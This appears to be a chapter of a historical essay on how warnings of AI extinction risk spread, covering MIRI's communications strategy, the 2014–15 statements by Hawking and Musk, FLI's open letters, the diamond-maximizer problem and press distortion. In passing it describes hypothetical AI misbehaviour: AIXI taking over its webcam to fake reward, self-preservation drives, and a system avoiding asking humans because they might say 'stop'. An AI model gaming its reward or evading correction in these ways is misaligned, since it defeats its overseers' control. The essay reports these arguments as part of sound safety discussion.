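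The public has not lost interest so far, though 2028 is still to come. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers*, discussion of extinction then spread further than even seasoned commentators on AI would have predicted. This counts against the idea that the warnings of 2023 had used up people's attention. It is less clearly an argument for publicity, because the article attributes much of the spread to fear being the simplest story to tell.

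### MIRI comes back

MIRI's leaders concluded in 2020 that the technical research programme they had begun three years earlier had largely failed. In 2023 they made policy and communication their priorities, because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and GPT-4 had been more capable than some of them expected. The public's reaction had also surprised them. An article that Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in March 2023, calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and he thought many non-specialists reacted sensibly.

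This last reason corrects what MIRI believed in 2013. Either inferential distance had never been as great as MIRI thought, or ChatGPT had reduced it by giving millions of people a capable AI system to talk to. The second explanation is probably more important, since MIRI's audiences in 2013 did respond poorly.

MIRI set out its new approach in May 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. It aimed to persuade the major powers to stop the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. Until they agreed, it asked for an "off-switch", meaning the controls over computing hardware and the procedures that governments would need to halt development if they later chose to. Neither request depends on knowing how to make AI safe. MIRI arrived at them by giving up on the technical solution that people in 2017 had been waiting for.

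MIRI also reversed its reasoning about other organisations. In 2013 it left public outreach to groups with more prestige. In 2024 it said that many other organisations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. MIRI would therefore say bluntly that it expected misaligned AI to kill everyone. It thought that audiences could tell when somebody was manipulating them, and that politicians would never pass strong enough laws if they had heard only a mild version of the warning. It accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

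MIRI wanted to reach policymakers first, then their advisers. It also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians like to please voters. It hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, and did not plan to make him more famous or to organise protests. MIRI asked people who had known about the risk for years, but had discussed it only with other insiders, to try talking to friends and family.

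The attention hazard was much smaller by then, since several companies were already openly trying to build superintelligence. Publicity might still encourage a government to join in, but it could also help to stop a race that had already started.

One person at MIRI who disagreed with the change thought that research was still the organisation's real strength, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and AI companies would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Someone outside MIRI predicted that it would have little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work.

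Publicising the risk ran into familiar practical difficulties. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe wrote that a team of two grew by three people in early 2024 and then disagreed about its readers. MIRI's senior staff knew many ways clever people misunderstand the argument, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each side doubted that the other's approach would work, and the manager concluded that this was a major obstacle to publishing anything.

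Only experiments could settle some of these questions, so MIRI began testing messages and holding long conversations with people with varying knowledge of AI. After missing its launch dates in 2024, it published a plain-language explanation of the problem on a new website. The LessWrong reader had asked for much the same document and tests more than a decade earlier.

### What MIRI has said since

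MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million on research, with most of the research money going to work on how governments could respond. Yudkowsky and Soares had already published a bestselling book on the risk, and interviews with them had received millions of views. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence, but reported that strangers seemed more aware of the problem than before and that some members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. These impressions come from an appeal for donations, in which MIRI also said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

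The appeal was a small test of the old claim that publicity brings in money. MIRI hoped for $6 million, including a matching grant of $1.6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the whole grant, but fell well short of its goal in the year it reached its largest audience. But it reported further generous donations the following June, and some of its earlier donors may have preferred to pay for research.

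In that June update, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hoped people who came for the everyday subjects would become more willing to consider its views on the long-term risk. Like the earlier outreach through Harry Potter, this is indirect. MIRI also asked readers to press politicians for an international halt and told them how to join a march in San Francisco, though it had said two years earlier that it would not invest in protests.

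By December 2026, MIRI was saying it had warned about extinction from AI for more than two decades. For about ten of those years, it had deliberately left most public warnings to others.

MIRI's most direct attempt to reach the public came in November 2026, with an advertising campaign against superintelligence made with a company called Don't Panic. The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, reported that MIRI planned to show the video in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. rcc approved of the attempt but not of the result. The video says that superintelligence threatens everything people love, without defining the word or giving a reason, and sends viewers to a website for the rest. Most people already agree that human extinction would be bad, but they don't know why a very capable machine would cause it.

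Another user thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. That may be enough to win support for a halt. But a viewer who never visits the website will leave the cinema with a general fear of machines, roughly what the public already had in 1987.

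## How did the risk reach the news in 2014 and 2015?

In 2013, when MIRI decided to leave public outreach to more prestigious organisations, newspapers seldom mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. By the end of January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about it, and reporters around the world had quoted them. None of the three had researched the problem, but people who had worked on it supplied a book and a research agenda, and some helped write the first article.

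### A film and four scientists

The Hollywood film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine, opened in April 2014. To coincide with its first weekend, Hawking wrote *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) for the *Huffington Post* with Stuart Russell and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. *The Independent*, a British newspaper, ran a slightly different version on 1 May and named only Hawking in the headline, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four.

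The article warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, which the film made tempting, might be "our worst mistake in history". It cited self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress. It argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. Such a machine could keep improving its own design, as Good had realised in 1965, and might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

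They also asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it expected to arrive in a few decades. Humanity would surely do more than promise to leave the lights on, they wrote, but that was roughly how it was treating AI. They named four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the subject: FHI, MIRI, the Cambridge centre and the new Future of Life Institute (FLI).

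This was a long explanation for a newspaper, but it left out the central step, which is why control might fail. The authors wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", but did not mention badly specified goals. A reader who had just seen the film would have learned that eminent scientists took its subject seriously, but not why a machine might do harm without being designed to be hostile.

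The authors had ties to the institutes they recommended. Moss (2014) noted on a Cambridge University website that week that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. Tegmark had also co-founded FLI, a new institute run by volunteers. The biographical notes under the *Independent* article gave their university posts but not these connections. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to Tegmark's later book, names his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and a Harvard student, Viktoriya Krakovna, as co-founders. The other two were Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

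### Musk and Hawking

Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was the next to make news. On 3 August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quoted this message and a second one, in which Musk hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but said it was "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.

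Thousands of people shared or endorsed the first message, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. ABC News covered it the next day in Newcomb's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), four weeks before the book that explained the warning went on sale in the United States.

Musk went further at an MIT symposium on 24 October. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, describing a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk also called AI potentially the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and wanted international regulation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that Musk said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*,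 would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible.

Musk's comparison to a demon illustrates overconfidence well, because the summoner thinks he can control something stronger than himself, but it misplaces the cause of the danger. A demon is evil before anyone summons it, whereas Omohundro's chess robot has no wish to hurt anybody. Arthur Samuel's 1960 objection to Wiener, that a machine is not a genie, also applies to Musk's comparison.

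Stephen Hawking gave his most famous warning about AI when the BBC asked him about the new system he used to type. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and engineers had just given him a system that learned how he thought and suggested the next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) reported his reply on 2 December: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

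Stephen Hawking found the simple AI of the time very useful, but he feared a system that could match or surpass people. He thought it would redesign itself faster and faster, while humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". This explains how machines might overtake humanity, but it makes the danger sound like a contest between two species and doesn't mention goals. The BBC balanced his warning with the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", though he admitted that nobody could know what a more intelligent machine would do.

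### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took a quieter approach. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), it barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. FLI did not announce the event until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*.

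Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI. They included Russell, Peter Norvig of Google, and all three founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, were also on the committee. So FLI had the field's leaders inviting their colleagues, which MIRI could not have managed.

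The programme covered four themes: the economic effects of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The session on the intelligence explosion, held on Sunday afternoon, was subtitled "science or fiction?" Musk, Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn spoke, and the panel included Vinge, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg of DeepMind. A *Wired* report, reproduced in CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015), treated it as remarkable that somebody as well known as Musk would address a conference on a subject "long the domain of obscure academics".

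### A letter that most researchers could sign

FLI published an open letter on 11 January, a week after the conference. It consisted of a short text, a longer research agenda and a list of signatures.

The first two of the text's four paragraphs describe recent progress in AI and its possible benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty. In the third, Russell and colleagues recommend more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the last, they call such research timely. The words "extinction", "superintelligence" and "risk" do not appear. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark, who had written of humanity's worst mistake eight months earlier, signed this request to study how to avoid "potential pitfalls".

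The twelve-page agenda was more specific. It covered autonomous weapons and liability for driverless car crashes as well as the loss of control over AI systems. Russell and colleagues warned that its examples were not exhaustive, so a signatory did not have to endorse any particular item. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's parent body, listed Daniel Dewey, one of its research fellows, as the author of the agenda, which Russell and colleagues later put their names to. The small group that had studied the problem for years therefore helped work out the details, and people with far more standing in AI vouched for the subject.

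More than 70 people had signed the open letter by the first day, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* soon reported over 1,000 signatures, and the total is now 11,251. FLI's list of prominent signatories puts AI researchers first. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, are in the top thirteen, while Musk is 37th and Hawking 46th. The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) named Hawking first and Musk third. The AI society's magazine printed the text as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015) and listed ten authors, all of them AI researchers or founders of AI companies.

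FLI said the conference aimed to find promising research directions, and a mild letter suited that aim. Researchers who disagreed about when AGI would arrive, or whether it would be dangerous, could still agree that somebody should study the question. Both Yudkowsky and a professor who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at one in a thousand could sign. The letter also presented the 2009 panel as a forerunner, so members of the society could see it as a continuation of the field's own work. Unlike Bill Joy, FLI asked scientists for more research, which gave signatories something to do.

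The drawback of this breadth became clear in December 2015. At a symposium alongside a large machine learning conference in Montreal, LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said that AI would lack the drives that make people harm one another. He could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine, though Omohundro had argued that one would arise without anybody building it in. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) also describes LeCun as unwilling to spend time on the possibility of AGI, which he thought very distant. He had signed the January letter and rightly saw no contradiction. Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared concern about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri, but he was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI.

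A signature on the letter is therefore good evidence that a researcher thought safety research was respectable, but very weak evidence that they feared extinction. That may have been the right trade-off for FLI. Researchers had long avoided the subject partly because it was embarrassing, and a list of signatories headed by the leaders of their profession made it less embarrassing, whatever those leaders privately believed.

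Reporters had a second story four days after the letter came out, when Musk announced on 15 January that he was giving FLI $10 million for research grants along the lines the letter proposed. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted his reason, that "AI safety is important".

### Gates, the weapons letter and the anthill

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sided with Musk while taking questions on the discussion site Reddit at the end of January, according to Sophos' *Artificial intelligence could make us extinct, warn Oxford University researchers* (2015). Gates expected machines to do many jobs for people first, without being superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades later, but he did not explain what would go wrong.

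Six months later FLI helped with another open letter, on the separate danger of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. Organisers released it on 28 July at the opening of IJCAI, the conference series where Russell had held his panel two years before. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) reproduces the text. The signatories thought such weapons feasible "within years, not decades" and expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

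The reasoning was partly self-interested. The letter argued that most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons, and did not want others to tarnish the field by doing so and cause a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. The signatories were 2,274 researchers in AI and robotics and 12,904 other people, so about 15% worked in the field.

Unlike the January letter, this one made a specific political demand. But the danger it described comes from people using machines to kill, and would exist even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. Jaron Lanier had wanted people to discuss a similar danger instead of autonomous algorithms. Hawking, Musk and Russell signed both letters, so a casual reader could easily have concluded that their earlier warnings were also about armed robots.

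Hawking addressed this confusion in October 2015, when he published his answers to questions on Reddit. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces them. An AI teacher complained that every class he taught led to what he called "The Terminator Conversation". He told his students that the real danger was software that ruthlessly optimises a function its designers wrote, and he asked Hawking whether he disagreed.

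Hawking agreed with him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote, and a superintelligent system would be trouble if its goals were not aligned with ours. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a green hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. The ants would drown even though the teacher didn't hate them. In another answer Hawking repeated Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, crediting him. He also told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

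This was the first statement by a famous speaker in these eighteen months to give the public the argument itself. Hawking blamed the media for the earlier confusion and wrote that they "often misrepresent what is actually said". That was only partly fair to the BBC, which had quoted him at some length. He had talked to the BBC about evolution and competition. He gave a better answer on Reddit because the teacher asked him a better question and he could take his time writing.

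### Why 2014?

Advances in AI partly explain the timing. Deep learning had been improving quickly since 2012, and Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 put founders who took the risk seriously inside one of the world's largest technology companies. That helps to explain why so many AI researchers went to Puerto Rico. It explains the headlines less well, because the *Jeopardy!* victory and Siri, which Hawking and his co-authors offered as evidence of progress, both dated from 2011. Better speech recognition also does not explain why the news was about extinction rather than jobs or privacy.

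Fame explains why a short message about a philosopher's book was news. The Christian Science Monitor remarked that Musk's comments would have been easy to dismiss if they had come from somebody less prominent. But fame does not explain why YouGov asked Americans about the sentence Hawking gave the BBC in December rather than his warning in May, when he was just as famous and gave fuller reasons. The December sentence was shorter and more alarming. Musk had also warned the public twice by then, so Hawking's second warning had the advantage of repetition that Kasperson and colleagues had described.

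Bostrom's book probably mattered less to the timing than its place in Musk's message suggests. Hawking and his co-authors published their article before the book came out, and Musk was already uneasy. Scripps News' *Elon Musk on AI* traced his public concern to a television interview in June, in which he discussed his investments in AI research. The book gave Musk an authority to cite and gave curious readers somewhere to find the argument. Without it, there would probably still have been headlines, but with even less substance.

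FLI's contacts explain well why AI researchers took part, but they don't explain much of the public alarm. Tegmark co-wrote the first article, and FLI ran the conference, published the January letter, received Musk's money and supported the weapons letter. Most of the alarming phrases came from Musk's tweets, his remark about the demon, Hawking's BBC interview and Gates's answer, and nothing suggests that FLI arranged any of these.

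When Bill Joy gave his warning in 2000, no organisation followed it up with a conference or a letter, no other celebrity repeated it within months, and AI had produced few impressive results. All three conditions were different in 2014, so comparing the two periods can't isolate one cause. Most likely, progress in AI made the warnings plausible, famous people made them news, and FLI kept attention on them through 2015 by giving reporters and researchers something new every few months.

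### What the famous speakers changed

Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 fit this account. When users connected AI with risk, they mostly meant existential risk, and that theme became popular only after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk spoke of the demon and Hawking spoke to the BBC. Experts' public statements set it off rather than an accident, which makes AI unusual among the hazards that Kasperson and colleagues had in mind. However, Twitter's users were not typical of the public, and the statements came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

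Opinion polls suggest a smaller effect on fear. Monmouth conducted its interviews in the spring of 2015, after the BBC interview, the January letter, Gates's remarks and both of Musk's warnings, yet the share of Americans who expected more harm than good from AI was almost the same as in 1987. Fear may have dipped in between and risen again in 2014. Still, judging by these polls, the warnings more likely gave people who were already uneasy a reason to talk about AI than frightened a previously calm public.

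Nobody seems to have questioned the same people before and after they heard Hawking or Musk in 2014, which would have been necessary to measure either speaker's effect directly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares in March 2026, and notes that there has been comparatively little such work.

The sociologist Vassilis Galanos focused more on who was giving the warnings. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of press warnings from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called the speakers "expanding experts", people with real expertise in one field who make claims in another, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI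 as Existential Risk*, he said that Hawking and Musk, who had "little to no AI programming knowledge", had popularised doomsday scenarios.

This is hard to dispute as a description of the headlines, but it fits the events behind them less well. AI experts took part from the beginning, though the press found them less interesting than Hawking. Russell co-wrote the May 2014 article, nine of the eleven organisers in Puerto Rico worked in AI, and thousands of researchers signed the weapons letter.

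Whether Hawking could program also has little bearing on whether he was right. His anthill answer rested on Omohundro's reasoning, which anyone can check without writing code. Galanos's complaint is stronger as a point about trust. Someone who believed the warning because Hawking gave it, without learning the reasoning, would have had no good way to respond if an equally famous person had told them not to worry.

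## What was lost between the research and the news?

By the end of 2015, a newspaper reader could easily have heard that AI might end the human race without learning why. Researchers had written down their reasons, but few of those reasons appeared in the news. A technical problem about making diamond shows where they were lost, and journalists removed fewer of them than their critics supposed.

### A machine that makes diamond

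In June 2015, Soares told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to write a program that reliably made as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky (2015) had posed the problem that April in *Diamond maximizer*, using diamond as an example because it has a clear physical definition, unlike happiness or justice. Assuming unlimited computing power rules out slow computers as the obstacle. If programmers still can't state this goal, they have little hope of stating a more complicated one.

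The obvious starting point was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formula for an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing the data it receives, favours simple programs that have predicted the data well, and takes the actions that should bring the most reward. Soares thought it powerful enough to destroy the world. But its reward depends only on its inputs, such as the picture from a webcam. If programmers reward it for pictures of diamonds, it can take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of diamonds.

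To make a machine pursue diamond itself, programmers have to score it on the state of the world, which means finding the diamond in the machine's model of the world. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call this the ontology identification problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a version of MIRI's research programme. An ontology is a list of the basic kinds of thing that exist, and the goal's ontology may not match the model's.

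The LessWrong article *Ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. In their machine's model, every atom is a number followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon's number is 6, so diamond is any 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s, and the machine's goal is to make as many of these as it can.

This works until experiments show that atoms have parts. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus some electrons, and would still want diamonds. The machine has no rule for doing the same. Its new model contains protons and electrons but no 6s, so the amount of diamond in it is zero whatever the machine does.

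Suppose the machine gives the new physics a probability of 99.9%. The other 0.1% goes to an odd theory in which atoms have no parts after all and a giant hidden computer is faking the experiments. Plan A would make a million tonnes of real diamond if the new physics is right, and nothing if the odd theory is right. Plan B would make one gram if the odd theory is right, and nothing otherwise. The machine scores them like this:

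- Plan A: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0 = 0 grams
- Plan B: 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 grams

It chooses plan B. In effect, its goal now applies only to a world that almost certainly doesn't exist, and it is not obvious how such a machine would behave.

Today's programmers know about protons, so they wouldn't make this exact mistake. But physicists may revise their theories again, and a machine would probably change its model long before that, perhaps because it found a more efficient way to represent diamond. Telling it to ask its programmers when unsure may not help, because its definition of a programmer could also depend on carbon atoms that it can no longer find. Writing any rule to translate the old goal into the new model also requires deciding questions nobody had considered, such as whether a carbon atom with two extra neutrons still counts.

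Nobody had a formula for such a rule. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, argued that the name covers many problems that need different solutions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of related obstacles, includes the broader difficulty that an agent's model of the world has to fit inside that world.

The diamond problem shows that researchers could not say what one kind of machine would do, but it is not a prediction of disaster. A sceptic could add that the deep learning systems of 2015 contained no hand-written list of atoms, so the problem might concern a machine that nobody will ever build.

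When somebody asked Soares how research done without a real AGI to study could be relevant later, he compared it to Andrey Kolmogorov's work formalising probability theory. While Kolmogorov was still working out what "probability" meant, he could not have said how his theory would help people reason. The comparison is a reasonable defence of doing the mathematics, but it also shows how far the research was from anything a newspaper could report.

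### What dropped out on the way

Published documents connect this problem to the headlines of January 2015. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Soares's paper on such problems on 22 January, eleven days after FLI's open letter. Russell and colleagues cite that paper in the version of the letter's research agenda that they published at the end of the year, in a list of topics that includes how agents "embedded in their environments should reason". The letter reduces the agenda to the statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". On the day the letter came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarised it as a call for "more research on robust and beneficial AI". A day later, Statt (2015) covered it for the technology site CNET in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*.

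Four parts of the researchers' argument matter most for understanding it. The table shows what remained of them at each step.

| Text | Conditions | Uncertainty | Malice | Request for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | A very capable system whose goals differ from people's | It may take ten years or a hundred | No reason to expect a "lust for power" | Yes |
| Agenda by Russell and colleagues | A system that picks the actions that best complete its task | Estimates of success "vary widely" | Plays no part in the argument | Yes |
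| Open letter | None | None | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Opening of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary | None | None | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Statt's headline | None | None | Suggested by "Protect Mankind From Machines" | No |

Most of the loss happened before any journalist was involved. FLI left the conditions and the reasoning out of the letter, which helped it collect signatures from people who disagreed about the danger. Reporters could have found both in the attached agenda, but a reporter with an hour to write a story is unlikely to read far into twelve pages on verification and control.

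Statt went further than the headline in the opening sentence, writing that people were decades away from building "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", but that experts were preparing for when machines become smarter than people, "not if". Russell and colleagues had claimed only that few researchers would confidently call the chance of success negligible. "Sociopathic" also gives the machine a bad character, though journalists weren't alone in describing the danger this way. Omohundro had compared his chess robot to a sociopath years earlier. Statt did quote the recommendation for expanded research, but lower in the article.

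In *AI Experts Sign Open Letter Pledging To Protect Mankind From Machines*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot, the user hypnosec then told readers that the experts wanted AI to be robust and beneficial "while protecting mankind from machines". This made CNET's description of the letter look like one of the letter's requests.

In their theory of social amplification, Kasperson and colleagues treated news of a hazard as a signal and called the people and organisations that pass it on "stations". A station can strengthen one part of the signal and weaken another. CNET's headline made the danger more vivid and left out the request for research. Kasperson and colleagues expected a risk to seem larger when people hear about it often, dispute it, dramatise it or describe it in words with strong associations. "Protect mankind" is dramatic, and "machines" has strong associations for anyone who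 has seen a film about a robot uprising.

The Twitter data that linked the spread of this fear to experts' statements come from *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), which applied this theory to AI. But a count of posts connecting AI with existential risk does not show how many explained the argument and how many repeated a headline.

### The letter and its headlines

The BBC News headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* reversed the letter's meaning, since the signatories had asked for more research. The story itself was better, describing the hoped-for benefits, mentioning the risk to jobs and quoting the letter's central sentence. It then returned to Hawking's remark about the end of the human race, from an interview the previous month.

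Gorey (2015) wrote in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal*, on the Irish site Silicon Republic, that hundreds of people had promised AI "won't end humanity". Nobody had made a deal or promised this. Gorey also reported that FLI wanted more regulation, which the letter does not mention.

Other outlets wrote accurate headlines. *The Independent* ran *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (Griffin, 2015), which is long. The news agency AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*, is only six words, one fewer than the BBC used. A lack of space therefore doesn't explain the mistakes.

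In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the journalist Erik Sofge called the BBC's headline a falsehood and accused many journalists of lying to their readers. He noted that neither the BBC nor CNET had quoted anybody who helped write the letter or the agenda. He thought both had relied on publishing quickly, and that reporters filled out such stories with old quotations from Musk and Hawking.

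Haste explains these stories better than lying does. The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" without saying what they are. A reporter who wanted to name them but had no time to call anyone could use what Hawking had said six weeks earlier. If FLI had put one sentence about badly specified goals in the letter, some reporters might have used it.

Sofge interviewed people involved in the letter, unlike the reporters he criticised. Bart Selman, who had contributed to both documents, told him they were meant partly to calm the hysteria in the press. Selman worried about faulty or over-eager programs that might meet a goal in a way nobody had anticipated. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and thought "a few people" could work on defining the problem. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence.

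Selman's technical reason was that more computing power often helps less than people expect. If the work needed to solve a problem doubles with each added variable, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A machine that redesigned itself might run into the same limit and improve slowly. This is a good objection to a sudden intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the limit lies anywhere near human ability. It also doesn't help with the diamond problem, which remains even with unlimited computing power.

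When Musk gave FLI $10 million, Sofge had to add an update admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was. Announcing the gift, Musk had said that one could imagine scenarios in which civilisation never recovers. The BBC had misreported what the signatories asked for, but it was correct to describe FLI as an organisation that "seeks to head off risks that could wipe out humanity", and some of the signatories did fear such risks. Sofge got the request right but understated the fears, partly because he had talked to Selman. Yudkowsky, who had signed the same letter, would have given him a very different interview.

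### The Terminator in the picture desk

Silicon Republic illustrated Gorey's story with a robot from *The Terminator*. Gorey wrote that many people see such films as science fiction but that FLI "certainly don't see it as a fantasy concept". The popular science site IFLScience ran a picture caption saying that leading thinkers wanted people to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators". Even *The Independent*, whose headline was accurate, showed Hawking alongside the machines from the film *I, Robot*.

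These pictures contradict the argument, since they suggest that the danger has a body and means people harm. The diamond machine could be dangerous without a body, even if its programmers gave it a peaceful goal. A careful reader might have learned this from a good article, but some people see only the picture and the headline.

Picture editors had difficulty illustrating the story because nobody can photograph a badly specified goal. When two senior AI researchers wrote about the risks that October, their article carried a photograph of Google's self-driving car. A similar photograph would have suited the January stories, since the agenda discusses driverless cars at length. But a car is less exciting than a metal skeleton, and it would not have shown readers why anyone had mentioned extinction.

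It is hard to know how much the pictures changed anybody's beliefs. Most readers had seen killer robots in fiction long before 2015, so the pictures may only have led them to assume that the news was about the same thing. That would still have done some harm, because readers who think they already know the story have little reason to look for a different argument.

### The researchers' complaint

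The researchers with the car on their page were Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, the field's main professional society, and Eric Horvitz, a former president. Both had signed the January letter. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, asked computer scientists to concentrate on five kinds of risk:

- Bugs are ordinary programming errors, which become more serious when software makes important decisions.
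- Cyberattacks could change how an AI system behaves, for example by tampering with the data it learns from.
- "Sorcerer's Apprentice" failures happen when a system carries out an instruction too literally.
- Shared control is dangerous when a system hands over to a person who hasn't been paying attention, as some airline pilots have found with autopilots.
- Socioeconomic effects include lost jobs and a less equal distribution of wealth.

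Dietterich and Horvitz thought an intelligence explosion conflicted with what computer scientists knew about the limits of learning and reasoning, though they admitted nobody had studied the possibility formally. They also thought a system wouldn't need to be very intelligent to be dangerous if people gave it control of weapons or financial markets. They wanted research on loss of control to continue, although they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future".

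Dietterich and Horvitz illustrated a Sorcerer's Apprentice failure with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" The car might drive at 125 miles per hour and endanger pedestrians. They rightly remarked that many of the frightening stories about superintelligence are variations on this theme. Their example explains better than any of the January headlines how a machine could be dangerous without malice. Unfortunately, it appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists.

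Dietterich and Horvitz proposed that AI systems should work out what people mean and ask when they are unsure. This is sensible advice for a car, but less reassuring for a system that can foresee that the answer might be "stop", because such a system has reason not to ask. Dietterich and Horvitz saw Sorcerer's Apprentice failures as a familiar problem that researchers were already working on, while Soares thought that people would need new theory before they could trust a much more capable machine. They disagreed more about whether ordinary progress would fix the problem than about what might go wrong.

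Other researchers were more worried about who was speaking for them. On 29 July 2015, IJCAI, the main international AI conference, held a panel on the subject. The panel description, *Who speaks for AI?* (IJCAI, 2015), complained that "ill-informed speculation" spread because nobody had the authority to answer it. That December, *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015) collected written replies from the panellists and others.

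Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the panel, wrote that he was used to silly reports about AI and had always joked about them over coffee. The new ones worried him because they quoted public figures with excellent scientific credentials, and their language resembled the way people had talked about nuclear weapons. He did not believe AI was an imminent threat to humanity. He objected that the debate was "completely uninformed" by the people who knew what AI could do, and he called the professional societies' silence deafening.

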